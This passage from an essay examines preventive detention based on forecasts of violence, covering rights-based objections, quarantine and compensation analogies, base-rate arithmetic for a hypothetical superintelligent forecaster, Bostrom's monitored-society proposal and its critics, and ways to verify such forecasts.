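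Meyerson argues that forecasts of violence always resemble the evidence from the yard, because they compare a person with others who shared some of his characteristics. Even after correcting errors in his file, a man in the 20 per cent group can't prove that he is one of the four in five who won't attack anyone.

Her distinction is less sharp than she makes it. A man's letter setting out a plan to kill his neighbour is also evidence about him in particular. It helps explain any future attack, and he can challenge it by showing that someone else wrote it or that it is part of a novel. A forecast based on such a letter is closer to eyewitness testimony than one based on age and past convictions, even if both give a probability of 20 per cent.

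Meyerson's main argument is that the state's duty not to violate people's rights takes priority over its duty to protect them from others. When the state detains a harmless person, it commits an injustice itself, whereas when it releases someone who then attacks a stranger, it fails to prevent an injustice by somebody else. She therefore thinks the state can't simply trade wrongful detentions against prevented crimes. She rejects Stein's calculation for the same reason, although it also protects defendants. If he came to believe that wrongful acquittals did more damage than wrongful convictions, he would have to lower his threshold.

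She accepts cost-benefit reasoning for lighter burdens. A minimum driving age keeps some careful teenagers off the road, and a retirement age for pilots grounds some who can still fly safely. Detention is different because it takes away a person's liberty and, if he could have chosen not to offend, his chance to do so. Forecasts that use race are worse still. She cites a Texas death-penalty sentencing hearing at which an expert witness listed the defendant's Hispanic ethnicity among the signs that he would be violent.

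Meyerson would allow detention if the harm is grave, very likely and close in time, and if the state proves this with at least "clear and convincing" evidence. Grant Morris, writing about people with mental illness, proposed a stricter rule, under which the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt that there is a 90 per cent probability of violence or serious self-harm within six months. Both standards have two parts because a court needs to know how high the risk is and how far it can trust the estimate. A 90 per cent forecast from an untested tool shouldn't be enough to justify detention.

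The 10,000 people with a 20 per cent risk would go free under either rule, however serious the attack. If the attack is a robbery, this is a good way to protect the 8,000 who would not commit one. But if each of the 10,000 had a 20 per cent chance of releasing a poison that would kill a thousand people, freeing them would lead to about two million deaths. It would be very hard to justify freeing them on the ground that 20 per cent isn't "very likely". Meyerson allows public safety to take priority in exceptional circumstances, but she doesn't say that the required probability may fall as the harm grows.

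A government could partly accommodate both views by multiplying the burden on innocent people by a large number before using the formula. With a weight of 100, the threshold for a harm ten times the burden would rise from 9 per cent to 91 per cent. Meyerson would still object because a terrible enough harm could outweigh the burden at any fixed weight, though others will think that it should. Better forecasts can't resolve this disagreement over whether rights give wrongful detention a very large weight in the calculation or keep it out of the calculation altogether.

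### Defendants and everyone else

In *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), Mayson argued that the state should not detain an accused person on a risk that would not justify detaining anyone else. Suppose that half of the 10,000 people are awaiting trial and the other half have never been arrested, but each has a 20 per cent chance of committing a serious attack. If that risk doesn't justify jailing the 5,000 who have never been arrested, then on Mayson's view it doesn't justify jailing the 5,000 defendants either.

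An obvious reply is that the defendants' welfare should count for less because they have probably committed a crime and are partly to blame for the danger. Stevenson and Mayson consider this the hardest reply to dismiss, but think it conflicts with the presumption of innocence and the ban on punishment before trial. They concede that it can seem unjust to give a defendant's welfare the same weight as that of a person he has credibly threatened. But the forecaster has already used the arrest and the threat to reach the 20 per cent estimate. Using them again to give the defendant's suffering less weight would be a judgment about what he deserves, and no court has yet found him guilty.

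Mayson's principle doesn't set a threshold of risk for detention, and the article leaves that threshold open. A government could follow the principle by releasing all 10,000 people or by detaining them all. The principle's main effect is political, because most voters can safely assume that a rule for defendants will never apply to them, but they would examine much more closely a rule that let the police jail anyone with a 20 per cent risk.

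### Quarantine and compensation

Governments already confine innocent people because of harm they might cause. A health authority may quarantine everyone who shared a room with an infectious patient, even though most of them may never fall ill. If one in five people exposed to a disease becomes infected, a two-week quarantine confines four uninfected people for each infected one, the same ratio as in the group of 10,000. Many people who would oppose preventive detention at a 20 per cent risk would accept this quarantine.

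The cost-benefit formula can explain part of the difference. An infected person might start an outbreak that harms hundreds, and two weeks at home is a much smaller burden than months in jail. Quarantine also ends when the incubation period does, or earlier if a test shows that the person isn't infected. There is no such test for a man detained because he might be violent, and his risk may last for years.

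Meyerson adds that quarantining an infected person shows no disrespect for his free will, because he can't choose not to be infectious, whereas locking up a man because he might attack someone assumes that he will make the wrong choice. She expects standards as strict as Morris's to be easiest to meet in public health, where the scientific evidence may be beyond doubt. But if only one in five people exposed to a disease catches it, quarantining them all fails Morris's 90 per cent test, however good the evidence is. Anyone who supports this quarantine must therefore accept a lower probability, at least when the confinement is short and the possible harm is large.

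If quarantine is the model for preventive detention, detainees also have a claim to compensation. They lose their freedom for everyone else's safety without having done anything to deserve it, much like a landowner whose field the state takes for a road. The state pays the landowner because it would be unfair for one person to bear the loss for something that benefits everybody.

The state couldn't pay only the 8,000 harmless people, because it doesn't know who they are. It would have to pay all 10,000, including the 2,000 who would have attacked someone. At £50,000 each for a year's detention, this would cost £500 million, or £250,000 for each attack prevented. Those 2,000 people haven't attacked anyone yet, though some taxpayers would resent paying them. The expense would also give the government a reason to look for cheaper and less drastic measures.

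Compensation makes detention fairer but not much less harmful, since money can't give a father back a year with his children. It also doesn't answer Meyerson's objection, because a state that violates someone's rights and then pays him has still violated them. Better conditions would reduce the harm itself. The Appeal describes American jails with filthy cells, extreme temperatures and frequent violence, none of which helps prevent crimes outside. If a government detained people only to keep others safe, it would have no reason to hold them in such places, and it could let them keep their phones, see their families and continue to work.

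## What a superintelligent forecaster would need

Even a government that compensated its detainees and treated them well would still need to limit how many harmless people it held. A *ratio standard* limits harmless people's share of all detainees, for example to 1 in 100, which requires a precision of 99 per cent. A *count standard* limits their number, for example to 100 people worldwide. A forecaster can meet the ratio standard and still fail the count standard badly, because 1 per cent of a large number of detainees can be far more than 100 people.

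The ratio matters most to a detainee, since it is the chance that someone in his position is harmless. People who are still free may care more about the count, because dividing it by the population gives the chance that the authorities will wrongly detain any given person.

### One person in a million

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were that easy, whatever the punishment. He bases this on the variety of human motives, including hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. He has no survey or crime figures to support the number, so it is only an illustration.

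Suppose exactly one person in a million would commit such an act, and would do so within a year. That is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. A predictor with a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent would flag 7,920 of them, along with about 80 million other people. Only about 1 flag in 10,000 would be correct. If Bostrom's guess were ten times too high, the predictor would still flag about 80 million innocent people, but only about 1 flag in 100,000 would be correct.

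For 99 per cent of the flags to be right, the predictor could wrongly flag only 80 people. Its false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100 million, a million times lower than before.

Such a forecaster would rarely flag innocent people, but it would still miss 80 of the 8,000 attackers, who could each destroy a city. To have a 99 per cent chance of missing nobody, it could miss no more than about 1 attacker in 800,000 on average, assuming that its misses were independent. In most of the earlier examples, a city could protect innocent people by acting only on the surest forecasts and accepting more misses, but this is a bad policy when a single miss can kill a million people.

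Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to use a technology that could devastate civilisation might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, so a forecaster that flagged only the clearest half of the cases would achieve very little. Nobody knows in advance how destructive the technology would be. Devastating civilisation might take a thousand attackers, or ten, or one, and he treats these possibilities as roughly equally likely. On that assumption, each further halving lowers the risk by the same amount. Catching 99 per cent of the attackers amounts to between six and seven halvings, so it would remove roughly a third to two thirds of the risk.

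### The same calculation for homicide

The UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions* puts the global homicide rate at 5.1 victims per 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 408,000 victims a year. Arab News' *Five women killed each hour by relatives in 2025* (2026) reports that 78,000 women and girls were killed in 2025, 19 per cent of all victims, which implies a similar total.

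A forecaster would have to identify killers, but the homicide rate counts victims. *Intentional Homicide* (2026), which explains how the UN Office on Drugs and Crime compiles these statistics, defines the rate this way and describes the global total as partly an estimate, because many countries don't report every year. The number of killers can differ from the number of victims, since one person may kill several people and several people may kill one person together. The table assumes one killer for each victim and a sensitivity of 99 per cent throughout.

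| | Mass destruction | Homicide |
|---|---|---|
| People who would act within a year | 8,000 | 408,000 |
| Innocent people flagged at a false positive rate of 1% | 80 million | 80 million |
| Precision at that rate | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| False positive rate needed for 99% precision | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Innocent people flagged at 99% precision | 80 | 4,080 |

With the same precision of 99 per cent, the homicide forecaster would burden 51 times as many innocent people, because there are more killers to find. It would burden 4,080 in the first year and another 4,080 the next. To burden only 80 a year, it would need a precision of 99.98 per cent.

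Even so, many people would have good reason to accept a homicide forecaster with 99 per cent precision. An average person's chance of wrongful detention would be 1 in 2 million a year, or about 1 in 33,000 over sixty years, compared with about a 1 in 330 chance of dying by homicide over the same period at today's rate. A forecaster with a 1 per cent false positive rate would instead wrongly flag about 45 per cent of harmless people at least once in sixty years, if each year's errors were independent.

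These averages hide large differences between regions. The UN Statistics Division reports 19.3 victims per 100,000 people in Latin America and the Caribbean and 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. If the forecaster had the same error rates everywhere, about 1 flagged person in 375 would be innocent in Latin America and the Caribbean, compared with 1 in 18 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. A forecaster with a precision of 99 per cent worldwide would therefore have a precision of only about 94 per cent in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, which includes Japan.

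### When the whole model is wrong

A designer who claims a false positive rate of 1 in 100 million is assuming that the forecaster works as intended. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that any calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

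Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening when the argument is flawed, its overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The formula also applies to a forecaster if *X* means that it wrongly flags a particular harmless person. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model of human behaviour has a serious flaw, which would make it flag 1 harmless person in 1,000. In the mass destruction example, its expected false positive rate then rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in a million, and the expected number of harmless people it flags rises from 80 to about 8,080.

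That average is misleading because the actual number will almost certainly be different. The forecaster has a 99.9 per cent chance of flagging about 80 innocent people and a 0.1 per cent chance of being broken and flagging about 8 million. A man who knew only that he had been flagged could conclude that the forecaster had a roughly even chance of being broken, because a broken forecaster flags about a thousand times as many people in total as a working one.

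The authorities would notice 8 million flags, since they expected about 8,000. But a different flaw might make the forecaster flag 8,000 of the wrong people, and the total would then look normal.

Serious flaws are not rare in human work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 biomedical papers in every 1,000 if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They also describe a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State that had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the argument that it couldn't destroy the Earth. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. The corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

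One influential analysis of that accelerator took about thirty steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one mistake overall. A forecast of what a particular person will do next year might need many more steps. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later accelerator below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. It argues that the chance of the safety assessment being wrong is the main limit on how safe anyone can call the machine.

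A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes than physicists do. But if a flaw would make it flag 1 in 1,000 harmless people, the chance of such a flaw would have to be below 1 in 100,000 to keep the expected number of extra false positives under 80. The authorities would also need a reason, independent of the forecaster, to believe the chance was that low.

Some very small probabilities are still justified. As Ord and colleagues note, nobody could run a lottery without them. Lottery organisers can rely on them because they know exactly how a lottery works and have held many draws. The argument makes little difference to moderate forecasts. If a forecaster gives a chatbot user a 3 per cent chance of attacking someone, a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model is wrong hardly changes the estimate.

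### What outsiders could check

An inspector could be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of flags are right only after leaving about 300 flagged people free and seeing every one of them commit the act. No government would allow this test if the act could destroy a city.

Inspectors could test the forecaster's accuracy with sealed forecasts of acts that nobody was going to prevent, such as shoplifting. The forecaster would list names and probabilities, and an independent body would lock the list away for a year. If the list gave 10,000 people a 99 per cent chance of shoplifting, about 100 of them should not have done it by the end of the year. If 900 had not, the true figure would be 91 per cent. Inspectors would need a better record of thefts than the police have, or they would count undetected shoplifters as false positives.

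Ord and colleagues recommend checking estimates of catastrophic risk in a similar way, by testing whether the same model correctly predicts smaller, more common disasters. A forecaster that predicted shoplifting badly would deserve little trust when predicting murder. But predicting shoplifting well would be only weak evidence that it could predict mass destruction, because shoplifters are numerous and often reoffend, while a person planning to destroy a city may have done nothing like it before and may take great care to hide the plan.

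Past murders would make a more relevant test, without putting lives at risk. Inspectors could give the forecaster only records from before 2020 and ask it who killed someone in the following five years. They would have to keep later information out of both the records and the AI's training, which would be hard if it had learned from newspapers and websites. The people in those records also didn't know that a forecaster would study them, so the test can't measure how people might change their behavior once they know.

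Ord and colleagues think independent replication is the most effective way to remove many errors. If two forecasters each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. The authorities could then act only on people whom both had flagged. But the second forecaster would need different data and designers, or it might share the first one's flaw. Ord and colleagues also suggest that one team should try to estimate a risk objectively while another argues that the danger is real. For a forecaster of individuals, the second team should instead argue that the flagged person is harmless, because if that were true, detaining the person would prevent anyone from finding out.

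Forecasts are easiest to check when they concern things that already exist. If a forecaster claims that a woman is building a weapon in her garage, the police can search the garage, but they have nothing to look for if the claim is that she will decide to build one next spring.

### Waiting until someone prepares

Dangerous people make up a far larger share of those who have begun to build a weapon than of the whole population. Suppose that all 8,000 attackers must first assemble an unusual set of parts, and that 800 researchers and hobbyists assemble the same parts for harmless reasons. The base rate among these 8,800 people is 91 per cent. To reach 99 per cent precision, a forecaster would need a likelihood ratio of only about 10, compared with about 99 million in the whole population.

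Waiting also spares people who would have changed their minds. A man may think for months about an attack and then lose interest, fall in love or never get round to buying what he needs. If the police detain him in the first month, he is a false positive they could have avoided by waiting.

If the police wait, they may arrive too late. If 1 attacker in 20 finished before they got there, 400 of the 8,000 attacks would succeed. Bostrom notes that how feasible it is to intercept an attack depends on how long the attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can tell them from ordinary behaviour. The police would have plenty of time to stop someone building a weapon that takes a year in a large laboratory, but almost none if a person could make it in an afternoon at the kitchen sink.

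Waiting does little to stop people who kill in a quarrel, because the police would already have to be in the room. Even when a killing is planned, waiting works only if there is a way to see the preparations of people nobody yet suspects.

### Bostrom's monitored society

Detecting preparations wherever they happen would require surveillance everywhere. Bostrom describes an imaginary "High-tech Panopticon" in which every person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If the activity looks suspicious, the system relays the feed to a "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer to explain or to show more of the scene. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. An arrest follows only in the few cases where someone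 refuses to stop after repeated warnings.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how governments might use such a system. He also includes safeguards, such as blurring intimate body parts, hiding names and faces until an investigation needs them, and monitoring the officers. He calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

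This system mostly observes what people are doing instead of forecasting what they will do, so it could make very few wrongful arrests. But if it mistakenly relayed each person's feed to officers once a year, they would look in on about 22 million innocent people every day. At ten minutes each, this would take a little over 800,000 full-time officers, which a world government could probably afford. Most of the burden would not be included in the number of wrongful arrests, because all 8 billion people would have to wear the tag.

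In a note, Bostrom suggests that randomly chosen citizens could do some of the reviewing. A hundred of them would watch an anonymous feed, and the authorities would see it only if at least ten thought it needed investigation. If each citizen had a 5 per cent chance of flagging a harmless feed, and they judged independently, about 3 per cent of harmless feeds would reach the authorities. But their mistakes would probably overlap, because a scene that looks strange to one viewer is likely to look strange to others.

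Bostrom thinks that without universal monitoring, frightened governments might jail anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city, even if the indicators were unreliable. He predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, though he does not recommend this.

With 8,000 plotters, that policy would put 800,000 innocent people in prison. It would also need a far better forecaster than any that exists. The forecaster would have to flag every plotter and only 1 in 10,000 other people, which means a likelihood ratio of 10,000, more than 2,000 times that of COMPAS in Florida. A panicked government might start making arrests with a much weaker tool before calculating how many innocent people it would flag. With COMPAS's ratio of 4.3, a flagged person's chance of being a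 plotter would be about 4 in a million, far below the 1 per cent threshold, and the list would include more than 200,000 innocent people for each plotter.

Bostrom mentions two milder policies. A government could bar people it only weakly suspects from the equipment they would need, or it could require only people on a list of "heightened concern" to wear the tag. In the example, the second policy would make 800,000 innocent people wear a tag instead of sending them to prison, and everyone else would go without one. That would be a great improvement if the list were right, but the government would again have to predict who belongs on it.

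### Objections to the monitored society

Bostrom writes that he will say "almost nothing" about the potential downsides of preventive policing and stronger global government, partly because they are already well known. He adds that this doesn't mean he thinks the objections are weak. Later in the paper, he mentions several. Despotic governments could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unusual beliefs or ways of life. People who thought everything they did was being recorded might become more guarded and conventional. Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh these downsides.

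He does argue against waiting until a danger appears to build the system. Building it would take years, but a blogger might publish instructions for mass destruction at any time. Governments could therefore build the system in advance and keep it on standby. He accepts that this would create a risk of totalitarianism, since a future government would only have to switch it on.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously but calls Bostrom's remedy extreme. He thinks it is best considered only if civilisation is very likely to be this vulnerable and a catastrophic technology is about to arrive. Even then, he writes, it isn't clear that any benefit would outweigh the harm. He suspects there are other solutions but doesn't describe them, because he isn't yet sure which is most promising. His objection is therefore incomplete, since anyone who rejects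 the tags still has to explain how to stop the 8,000 attackers. But those who want to monitor 8 billion people should bear most of the burden of proof, especially when the figure of 8,000 rests on a guess.

Nielsen also asks whether a surveillance system could make people freer. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet such companies seem to have done much less harm than he would have expected. The comparison is limited because a government that ran the freedom tags could arrest people, while Apple, as he acknowledges, doesn't have power over his life and death.

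He proposes looking for what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it would protect people's liberties while detecting catastrophic threats. He doesn't think mathematical proof is possible for a real-world system. But he sees room for improvement, because most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight and little competition, and have rarely shared their work with bodies that have different motives. Bostrom similarly suggests a system that could operate only with permission from several independent parties.

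These proposals mainly address abuse by the people in charge. Even with perfect safeguards against abuse, honest officials could detain thousands of harmless people because the forecaster was wrong. Shared control would also reduce honest mistakes if each party examined the evidence separately and could refuse to act, but not if they all approved whatever the same forecaster recommended.

### Conversations, locks and guards

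If the authorities only talked to the people they flagged, false positives would matter much less. If the homicide forecaster with a 1 per cent false positive rate flags about 80 million innocent people in a year, and someone talks to each of them for half an hour, the conversations take about 4,600 years of their time in total. Imprisoning 4,080 innocent people for a year each would take almost as much. Hardly anyone would consider the two policies equally bad, because a person can easily spare half an hour but not a year. The number of innocent people flagged therefore means little unless we also know the burden on each of them.

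The value of the conversations depends on how many deaths they would prevent. If they stopped 10 per cent of the flagged killers, they would save about 40,000 lives a year, or one for every 2,000 conversations. That would be an excellent use of 1,000 hours. But the 10 per cent is an assumption, and a conversation might not stop a man who loses his temper three months later. It would be even less likely to stop Bostrom's attackers, whom he defines as people that no punishment can deter.

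Even a conversation can do harm, because it is frightening to hear from an official that a machine has flagged you as someone who may kill, and neighbours or employers might find out. A benevolent superintelligence could offer flagged people something they want, such as counselling, a better job or somewhere else to live. People flagged wrongly would then benefit from the forecast, though they might still resent the reason for the offer. Others might try to look dangerous to get the same offer, which would make the forecasts less accurate.

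Governments can avoid judging individuals by controlling dangerous materials. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for making it. Every customer would face the same checks, and the companies wouldn't need to predict which customers were murderers. Refusing someone's order would burden them much less than detaining them, although strict checks would slow useful medical research.

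This works only if the materials are rare. In Bostrom's example of a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery, governments would have to confiscate things that people use every day. He thinks they could ban glass production, but that old glass would remain everywhere and civilisation couldn't do without metal.

Guarding targets has similar limits. Locked cockpit doors protect every flight without anyone deciding which passengers are dangerous, but a government can't seal off every city or separate the members of every family. According to Arab News, a partner or family member killed about 60 per cent of the women and girls who were killed in 2025, compared with 11 per cent of male victims. A refuge can protect a woman without the state locking up a husband who may be harmless, but it shifts the burden from the possible offender to the possible victim, who has to leave home.

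### Telling people about their forecasts

A forecaster could warn a man that he is likely to attack someone. He might then sell his gun, stop drinking or stay away from the person he was angry with. He might also have an innocent explanation that the forecaster had missed, such as researching poisons for a novel. In Bostrom's monitored society, the officer can begin by asking the person wearing the monitoring device to explain, which gives harmless people a chance to clear themselves before they face anything worse.

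A forecast about a man who hasn't heard it may become wrong once he hears it. Suppose he has a 30 per cent chance of attacking someone if nobody warns him, and that hearing a forecast of *p* per cent lowers his chance to 30 − *p*/2 per cent. A forecast of 30 per cent would then be too high, because hearing it lowers his chance to 15 per cent, and a forecast of 15 per cent would be too low, because hearing it lowers his chance only to 22.5 per cent. The only forecast that is still correct after he hears it is 20 per cent, because 30 − 20/2 = 20.

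A forecaster that understood how a man would react to its predictions could find a probability of his attacking someone that would still be accurate after he heard it. It couldn't always find a yes-or-no prediction that would. A stubborn man might attack if he were told he wouldn't and refrain if he were told he would, so either prediction would be false once he heard it.

A warning could also make the danger worse, because someone determined to destroy a city would learn that the authorities suspect him and might hide his preparations or act sooner. If warnings made half of 1,000 dangerous people give up but helped 10 others avoid arrest, the result would be good if they were planning ordinary assaults and terrible if they each had a weapon that could kill a million people. The authorities would therefore have the most reason to keep forecasts secret when the possible harm was greatest,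 and a person who doesn't know about a forecast can't show that it is wrong.
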